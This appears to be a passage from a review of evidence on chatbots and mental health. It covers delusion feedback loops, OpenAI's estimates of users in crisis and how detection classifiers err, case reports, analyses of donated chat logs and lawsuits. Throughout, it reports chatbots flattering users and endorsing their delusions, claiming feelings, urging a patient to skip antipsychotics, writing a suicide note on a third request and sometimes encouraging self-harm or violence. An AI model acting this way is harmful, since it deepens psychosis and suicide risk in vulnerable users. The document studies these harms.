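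The first model fitted the data much better. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting influence on users. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its past endorsements had raised the odds of another at least sevenfold. This adds to the usual explanation, sycophancy, because a chatbot could keep a delusion going just by staying consistent with what it had already written. If so, starting a new conversation should help, unless memory features carry the delusion over.

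The study relies on the order of messages, and order alone cannot establish cause. A worsening illness could both make the user's messages more delusional and draw more agreement from the chatbot. The labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from how firmly they believed it. The participants had donated their chats to a study of chatbot harms, so the results may not apply to other users.

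### Long context, memory and constant availability

Longer conversations should strengthen the loop, because each reply builds on more earlier agreement. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the failure rate to 41.1%.

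Memory could extend the effect from one conversation to the next, but the evidence is mixed. Jain and Park found that stored user profiles increased over-agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem does not seem inherent to memory. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes. Participants also felt that relationship-seeking chatbots were tailored to them even without this access, so a warm manner may matter more for attachment than memory does.

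Because chatbots are always available, people can get more replies from them, and in the worked example the number of replies mattered as much as how convincing each one was. A man with a theory of physics might see an interested friend once a week, but he can get ten replies from a chatbot in one morning. Mehta and colleagues also point out that influence accumulates when each new delusional message arrives before the effect of the last has faded. A night's sleep or a day with other people would give that effect time to fade.

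*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that giving the model a score for delusional language in the user's latest message could slow or reverse the rise in such language.

### Who may be more vulnerable

An isolated person has fewer people around to question a strange idea and more free time to discuss it with a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues add that loneliness makes people more likely to attribute human qualities to devices. They also expect socially anxious people to be at greater risk, because a chatbot cannot reject them and time spent with it takes away chances to learn that other people are less frightening than they seem.

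People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. In the worked example, a man who gave each reply a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 1.5 would be 99% certain after ten replies. Lack of sleep could add to the risk, since it can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Both mania and a chatbot that is always available can keep a person up at night.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues include adolescence and low digital literacy among the factors that may affect how people judge a chatbot's reliability and limits. Evidence on adolescents is limited. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is consistent with distress leading some young people to use chatbots, but doesn't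 support the idea that dependence then worsens their mental health.

Much of the case for these risk factors is based on what psychiatrists know about people's lives away from chatbots. That knowledge gives good reasons for concern about particular groups, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much greater their risk is.

### Chatbots as a moderating influence

The opposite theory is that chatbots make people's beliefs more accurate. Companies train them on large amounts of expert writing, and they can keep answering objections politely for longer than most human experts would. The philosopher Dan Williams made a broad version of this case in an essay in March 2026. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his thesis that social media shifted power from experts to the public, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". According to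 the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on the writer Dylan Matthews's argument that chatbots bring people's views of reality closer together.

On this theory, people who talk to chatbots about public questions should move towards expert opinion and away from extremes. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis for the *Financial Times*, Burn-Murdoch found that all the chatbots he tested nudged conversations in that direction. According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch used 61 topics from a large American election survey and simulated users, half of them with political views modelled on those of real Americans. The effect held on average even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings. As in the study by Dohnány and colleagues, though, the tests involved no real users.

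Two experiments with real people suggest that the benefit depends on whether the chatbot disagrees with the user. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that conversations that defied partisans' expectations reduced polarization, including hostility between the two sides, without changing views on the issues. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot with opposing views were more likely to change their position in a later discussion with another person. However, Mehta and colleagues note that directly contradicting a delusion often does not work.

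Both theories could be right about different subjects. Correction is more plausible when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, because the model's training data contain a strong expert consensus and the answer may be much the same whatever the user hopes to hear. Amplification is more plausible when someone asks whether their sister secretly resents them, or describes a supposed discovery that no expert has examined, because the chatbot has little to go on except the user's account.

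Even on public questions, people can come to agree on something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) extends the feedback loop from one user to a whole population, in which people and AI models influence each other. In its mathematical model, a community with this loop and moderate mutual trust inevitably settles on a false belief. Researchers who find that chatbots bring people's opinions closer together would therefore still need to check whether those opinions had become more accurate.

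## Company records of crisis and dependence

The closest thing to a count of chatbot users in serious trouble is a set of three estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025, along with an update to ChatGPT's default model. The estimates depend on how well software recognizes signs of crisis in what people write.

### OpenAI's three estimates

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and reckless decisions. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

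OpenAI's chief executive had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The table converts the rates into numbers of users for that total and for the 1.2 billion OpenAI was citing by September 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users (October 2025) | At 1.2 billion users (extrapolation) |
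|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes the rates have stayed the same, but they may have changed. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model since then, and the 400 million newer users may differ from the earlier ones in age, country and reasons for using it.

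Some users showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total for October 2025 would have been between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, and nearly 3 million, if they did not overlap at all. The estimates also do not cover every kind of distress. OpenAI gave no separate rate for depression, saying that its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute cases. Someone who feels hopeless for months without mentioning suicide might not appear in any of the three groups.

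The attachment category comes close to emotional dependence. OpenAI's guidelines distinguish healthy use from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. But software can only analyze what a person types, so it may flag someone who claims to prefer ChatGPT to their friends but still sees them, and miss someone who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it.

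OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show signs of attachment, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The last figure includes implicit signs, whereas the estimate of 0.15% of users counts only explicit ones. Gizmodo calculated that, at 18 billion messages a week, 0.01% is 1.8 million messages with signs of psychosis or mania. That is roughly three for each of the 560,000 users in this group, compared with an average of more than 20 messages of all kinds per user per week. The typical person in the group therefore doesn't seem to spend the whole week in delusional conversation, although a few may do so while many others send a single worrying message.

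### How detection works and how it fails

To estimate such rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and had outside mental health experts review them. Its systems then flag conversations that appear to match the guides. They could wrongly flag a novelist drafting a suicide scene or a nurse asking about overdoses, and could miss a suicidal person who only asks how to put their affairs in order.

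A system can catch more real cases by flagging more doubtful ones, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts text into categories, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 630 people correctly and 9,993 by mistake:

share of flags that are right = 630 / (630 + 9,993) ≈ 5.9%

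Such a classifier would flag 1.06% of users, 15 times the true rate. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 8.5 million a week, far too many for human reviewers to check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to review.

OpenAI's system must make far fewer false alarms than this, at least if 0.07% is simply the share of users it flagged. In that case, false alarms could not exceed 0.07% of users, since they would then outnumber all the flags. But even an error rate below that limit could greatly distort the estimate. If researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can correct for it:

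true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. The next table applies the formula to a flagged share of 0.07%, using invented error rates.

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | True rate | People, of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
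| 50% | 0% | 0.14% | 1.1 million |
| 90% | 0% | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 90% | 0.03% | 0.044% | 360,000 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.011% | 90,000 |

The highest result is more than 12 times the lowest, although every row starts from the same flagged share. OpenAI called its numbers initial estimates and acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. It did not publish either error rate in its announcement or in the accompanying technical document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It is also unclear whether it corrected its estimates for errors.

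The message figures are some evidence that the flags were not just random mistakes. Random mistakes would have scattered the 1.8 million flagged messages over nearly as many users, but the messages seem to have come from about 560,000 people. That is what one would expect if some people had real symptoms that appeared in several messages. However, repeated mistakes about the same person would also produce clusters, for example if a novelist wrote about a manic character every day.

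False alarms may also make heavy users look more troubled than they are. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm that week, while someone who sends 2,000 has about a 2% chance. A correlation between heavy use and signs of crisis could therefore come partly from these errors.

Reviewers can check for false alarms fairly easily by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but finding missed cases takes much more work. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, reviewers would have to read about a million random messages to find 100 examples. They might also disagree about which messages show those signs. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating the replies, not the users' symptoms,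 but symptoms are also difficult to judge from a few typed lines.

The consequences of a mistaken flag depend on how the company uses it. A false alarm in a statistical estimate harms nobody directly. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, however, can notify someone the user has chosen. Trained reviewers check every notification before it is sent, but OpenAI warns that a notification may still not reflect what the user is experiencing.

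### Comparison with the general population

Rates in the general population offer one way to judge whether OpenAI's rates are high. In the US government's annual household survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults in recent years have reported seriously considering suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% have reported making a plan. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 worldwide, or 0.33%, has schizophrenia, one of several disorders that can involve psychosis.

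OpenAI's rates are lower than all of these, but they cover a single week and only what people choose to write. If 1.5% of adults make a suicide plan each year and each spends two weeks planning, about 0.06% are planning in an average week. If planning lasts eight weeks, the figure is 0.23%. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, so whether it is higher or lower than expected depends on the assumed length of such crises and on how many people in that state would tell ChatGPT.

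The comparison for psychosis is no easier. Many people with schizophrenia have few symptoms in a given week because treatment is working, and others may be too unwell or too suspicious to use a chatbot. But OpenAI's category also includes mania, which usually occurs in people with bipolar disorder rather than schizophrenia.

Even with perfect measurements, comparing the rate of crises among ChatGPT users with the general population's would not show whether ChatGPT causes crises. The rate among users could be higher because people in distress turn to a free service that is available at any hour, or lower because users were already younger, healthier or better off than average. If the rates matched, ChatGPT might still be making some people worse while helping a similar number of others.

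Such a comparison could also miss a substantial harm. If ChatGPT caused one in ten of the cases of psychosis or mania, that would be 56,000 of the 560,000 people in a given week. Without ChatGPT, the rate would have been 0.063% instead of 0.07%, and nobody knows the expected rate precisely enough to detect that difference.

Tracking the rate as the chatbot changes would be more informative. If signs of delusion rose among the same users after the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and fell when OpenAI withdrew it, the update would be a plausible cause. But Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while disturbing conversations were spreading, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could still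 run newer classifiers on the older conversations it has kept, though people who had a frightening experience may have deleted theirs.

### Later records and other companies

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described high-risk cases as rare but gave no new rates. The update concerned warning signs that emerge gradually or across separate conversations. Detecting these signs should reduce the number of missed cases, so a later estimate could be higher even if users' mental health had not changed. In 2025, OpenAI had cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with its first ones.

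OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average could be this low even if a few teenagers used it very heavily. If 98% spent ten minutes a day and 2% spent three hours, the average would be just over 13 minutes. OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. This doesn't show how much the reminders helped, because it is not known how many teenagers would have stopped anyway.

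Tests published the same day suggested that OpenAI's systems may miss serious cases. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The tests do not show how accurate the 2025 estimates were, because a company may set a higher bar for alerting a parent than for counting a conversation in its statistics.

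Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude found that people's messages typically became more positive over the course of coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice. The company took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But people often end a conversation with thanks, and they could feel relief at the end whether the conversation had supported them or encouraged rumination. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. This could mean that few people asked for anything unwise, or that Claude agreed too readily.

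Anthropic checked its automated labels against those of human raters on a public set of conversations and refined its definitions until the two agreed more than 80% of the time. That may be enough for a broad category such as relationship advice, but it would not be enough for a sign found in 0.07% of users, because false alarms could outnumber real cases even if they were only a small part of the remaining disagreement.

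### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked more closely at the people who use ChatGPT most. OpenAI's researchers analysed the usage records, and the MIT group advised on a survey. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

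Each day from late 2024, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in this voice mode. Anyone who made the list once stayed in the study as a "power user". The researchers compared these power users with randomly chosen users of the same mode, who may not have been typical of ChatGPT users either.

The researchers built 25 classifiers to detect emotional content in conversation transcripts. Each was a question that a language model answered with yes, no or unsure, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The software applied narrower ones, such as whether the user preferred the chatbot to people, only if a relevant broad classifier found something, so conversations that the broad classifiers missed were not checked further.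 The software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, which no person read.

Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues on every measure and more than twice as many on some, including pet names. Many of these cues are harmless. One classifier counted thanking the chatbot for being there as affectionate language, and another counted any mention of a personal problem. The results therefore measure how emotional the conversations were rather than how many users were unwell.

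The most important finding was that this emotional use was unevenly distributed. The researchers ranked about 6,000 mainly English-speaking power users by how often their conversations triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most of these users triggered them rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations. In the top tenth, about 600 people, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

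For example, if nine in ten users show a cue in 0.5% of their conversations and the rest show it in 20%, the top tenth accounts for more than 80% of the cues, assuming everyone has the same number of conversations. The study ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who expressed the most affection were not necessarily those who seemed loneliest. Because all 6,000 users were selected for heavy use of voice, the figures do not measure what share of all ChatGPT users have mostly emotional conversations.

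In November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited both groups to answer 11 questions. The survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority in either group felt this way. They also expected to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed. The answers may not represent everyone in the study, because people chose whether to respond and the survey appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

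The survey also provided a check on the classifiers. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with signs of loneliness, affection and requests for support. The classifiers therefore detected something related to how people saw ChatGPT, even if they misclassified individual conversations.

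The researchers then followed power users for up to three months to see whether their conversations became more emotional. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most showed little change or a decline, and a small group showed a rise. Evidently, dependence did not usually grow steadily over that period. But people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If a breakup, for example, had prompted that use, their conversations would probably have become less emotional later regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them. The researchers also could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the rise in the small group.

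Usage records can be misleading about causes, as a comparison of voice and text conversations shows. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But in the same team's four-week trial, people randomly assigned to voice did not clearly show more emotional cues than those assigned to text. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional contact probably choose voice. Records of heavy use could be misleading in the same way if people who are already lonely choose to spend more time with ChatGPT.

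Based on the study, some of OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. But some of their colleagues doubted the study because of its small size and loose design, three employees said in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article carried by Khaleej Times and copied on MIT Media Lab's website. OpenAI did not take up the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

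## Case reports, chat logs and lawsuits

Case reports, donated chat logs and court complaints cover far fewer people than company records, which can include a million flagged conversations. But they often include medical history, the family's account and the outcome, while company records may not show what happened to the people involved. Nearly all the cases in these reports, logs and complaints concern people whose use of a chatbot ended badly.

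### Patients with delusions

According to Futurism, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted in 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions. About two years later, doctors began publishing case reports about their own patients. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a San Francisco case as probably the first to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

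*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never had psychosis or mania. She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

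She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and reassured her about her sanity. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

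Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant, and she returned to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became psychotic again and spent three days in hospital. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and it had done little to encourage her beliefs. Her medication and sleep had also changed, so the relapse is not a good test of the chatbot's role.

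Drugs complicate another case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights and had long, intense conversations with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it.

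In his transcript, ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But overall it supported his grandiose beliefs and played down the possibility of mania, even after he had gone to hospital. He refused an antipsychotic, partly on a chatbot's advice. After doctors detained him, he agreed to take the drug. They also barred him from using ChatGPT. His delusions faded over two weeks, and his remaining symptoms cleared during a later six-week stay in a private unit. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause.

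The case of a Danish man in his twenties is harder to explain by other risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night. But he was under strain, with a master's thesis to finish and serious illness in his family. About three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt it knew him, and he began using it much more.

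Over the next few weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported the idea. His family eventually took him to hospital, where doctors sedated him against his will. He was discharged after five days and later admitted he had still been psychotic when he left but had known what to say to get out. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, yet seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

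He and his doctors believe that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and the order of events fits this view. But this may have been a first episode of bipolar disorder, which often comes in early adulthood, and his sudden passion for talking to a chatbot could have been an early sign of mania rather than its cause. Seven months without symptoms is too short to rule out bipolar disorder.

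In other published cases, it is even less clear that the chatbot caused the symptoms. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient who also had a drug-induced psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. But she also had a fever, a fast heartbeat and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain.

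The literature also includes fewer patients than some totals suggest. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review from July 2026, lists 35 reported instances, but some are commentaries or other reviews.

### Interference with treatment

Chatbots may also harm people who are already ill by turning them against their treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks of antipsychotic tablets had helped him little. A support worker learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

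Noah's doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a tablet. They talked with him about the danger of stopping medication rather than arguing about whether he was right. He also agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and join an in-person support group. Over about three months his beliefs weakened, and he became disappointed that the chatbot had misled him. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call their account a scenario and a vignette, so it may combine details from several patients.

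It is easier to see how a chatbot could do harm by encouraging someone to stop an antipsychotic than how it could cause psychosis. Doctors already know that stopping the drug can make psychosis worse, so they only have to show that the chatbot influenced the patient's decision. Even that can be uncertain, because people who don't believe they are ill often refuse medication without any encouragement.

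### A search of Danish health records

Østergaard's team looked for such problems in a much larger group by searching the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for notes that mentioned "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". They found 181 notes, which suggested possible harm in 38 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the main problem was worsened delusions, but there were also signs of worsening mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Fortune (2026) reports that chatbots relieved loneliness in 32 cases.

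The 38 patients are 0.07% of the group. OpenAI estimates that the same share of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this is a coincidence. The Danish figure covers several kinds of suspected harm, and the group includes patients who never used a chatbot and patients whom nobody asked about chatbot use.

Østergaard believes the study found only a small part of the problem. He also attributes some of the increase in such notes to growing awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. The Danish man's case supports both points. He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but staff did not ask more about it. His doctors learned how large a part it had played only after he read a newspaper article about AI and delusions and contacted the journalist.

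Doctors may also have missed benefits, since patients who find a chatbot comforting have little reason to mention it and psychiatrists have little reason to record it. Harm and benefit may therefore not be about equally common, even though similar numbers of patients were recorded as harmed and helped.

### What harmed users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives the most detailed account of the conversations themselves. The researchers recruited people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, partly through a support group and journalists. After leaving out logs that showed no signs of delusion, they analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Among the 11 people whose logs included dates, the messages spanned 346 to 1,006 days.

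Many of the conversations began with ordinary tasks. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. In nine of the logs, the user developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. Nine logs, including some of these, contained discussions of whether the AI was conscious. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

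To count such features, the researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 labels and narrowed them to 28. Some labels apply to the user's messages, such as suicidal thoughts or romantic interest in the chatbot, and others apply to the chatbot's messages, such as claims to be conscious. A language model then scored from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted each label. For most labels, the researchers counted messages that scored at least 7, but for labels about suicide and violence they generally required at least 9.

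| What the message does | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as conscious or as having feelings | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

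These percentages are probably too high. The researchers checked the software against their own judgement on 280 randomly chosen messages, each for a single label. The software found a match in 49 messages and a majority of the researchers found one in 25. Both found a match in 19. Two of the 19 people in the study also supplied nearly half of all the messages, so totals for the whole collection are weighted heavily towards their messages.

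The study also defines sycophancy broadly. It reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another, but both figures include messages that simply restate what the user wrote, which counsellors do to show they are listening. The 37.5% of messages that attach grand significance to the user or their ideas are stronger evidence of flattery.

Mehta and colleagues modelled how beliefs grew in the logs of 19 such users. They found endorsements of delusions in 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users'. Part of the gap may come from the length of the chatbots' replies, since a longer message has more room for a delusional statement.

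After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. If the user had just expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within three messages. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may talk for longer.

The researchers checked by hand every message the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicide and self-harm cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%, or about seven cases. For the messages about violence, most passages in the study that give a figure report that the chatbot encouraged it in about a third of cases, but another gives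 17%.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot identify which features of a conversation make delusions more likely. Many people who use chatbots heavily might receive just as much flattery without becoming delusional. Researchers could test this by collecting logs from people with similar histories and habits who stayed well.

### New illness, earlier illness or new content

Psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots contribute to these illnesses. A chatbot could make someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well, bring on an illness that would have appeared later anyway, or only determine what an existing illness is about.

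Pierre and colleagues find support for more than one of these views in their patient's case. Her second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that the chatbot may have been incidental to her illness. But they concluded from the logs before her first episode that ChatGPT had helped her delusions form. An outside psychiatrist, Amandeep Jutla, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might contribute to psychosis but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it.

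Individual cases can't settle the question, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot. Across a whole country, however, each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| If chatbots only… | First episodes per year | Average age at first episode | Delusions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause new illness | Rise and stay higher | Could go either way | More common |
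| bring illness on sooner | Rise, then return to the earlier level | Falls | More common |
| supply the content | No change | No change | More common |

For example, if chatbots made everyone who was going to develop psychosis fall ill a year early, the first year would have about twice the usual number of new cases, because it would include the next year's as well. After that, the yearly number would return to normal, although people would still be falling ill younger. Delusions about AI would become more common under all three explanations, so a rise in such delusions wouldn't help show which one is correct.

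Researchers could look for these patterns in national health registers, but small changes would be hard to detect because cannabis use, migration and changes in diagnosis also affect the number of new cases. A stronger study would link health records to dated records of chatbot use and compare heavy users with similar people who used chatbots little or not at all.

Exact dates would also make individual cases more informative. The British man's drug use clearly came before his delusional conversations. The Danish man increased his use of ChatGPT about a month before his family noticed a change in him, though he may already have been slightly manic. Relatives' accounts, sleep data and messages to friends could help establish whether symptoms began before or after heavy use.

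Mehta and colleagues note that it would be unethical to vary a chatbot's behaviour to see whether it makes people delusional. But researchers could test whether less chatbot use speeds recovery, by offering all patients the usual treatment and randomly choosing some for extra help in cutting down. If those patients recovered faster, it would suggest that chatbots can prolong psychosis, though not that they can start it. Researchers can't tell from the published cases whether cutting down helps, because doctors restricted chatbot use while also giving medication and other care.

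### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR on MPR News, describes the conversations.

She mostly used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and other everyday tasks. But she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist named Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it advised her to seek professional help and make a safety plan, and gave her a crisis line number. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one the third time she asked. Neither her parents nor her human therapist knew that she was suicidal.

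Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have been more likely to confide in someone, and might still be alive. The log isn't enough to confirm this, since people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, faulted ChatGPT for responding to what Rottenberg asked for but not necessarily to her state of mind, and for not exploring why she was unwilling to tell her therapist.

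OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds in difficult moments. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had designed an addictive product and offered it to children without adequate safeguards. She also alleged that the app's characters had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations, and that he had become dependent on the app and withdrawn from ordinary life. The company expressed sympathy and announced new safety measures. In court, it argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred her claims.

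In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed generally has to assume that the factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not mean that Garcia had proved her claims. The company later reached a mediated settlement with the family, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published by an app maker, that the settled Character.AI cases were dismissed in October 2026.

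Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy the same month. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company had struggled to earn enough revenue and faced several suits over the deaths of minors. A group of state attorneys general has told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and users' data privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

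Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. They allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but did not end the conversations.

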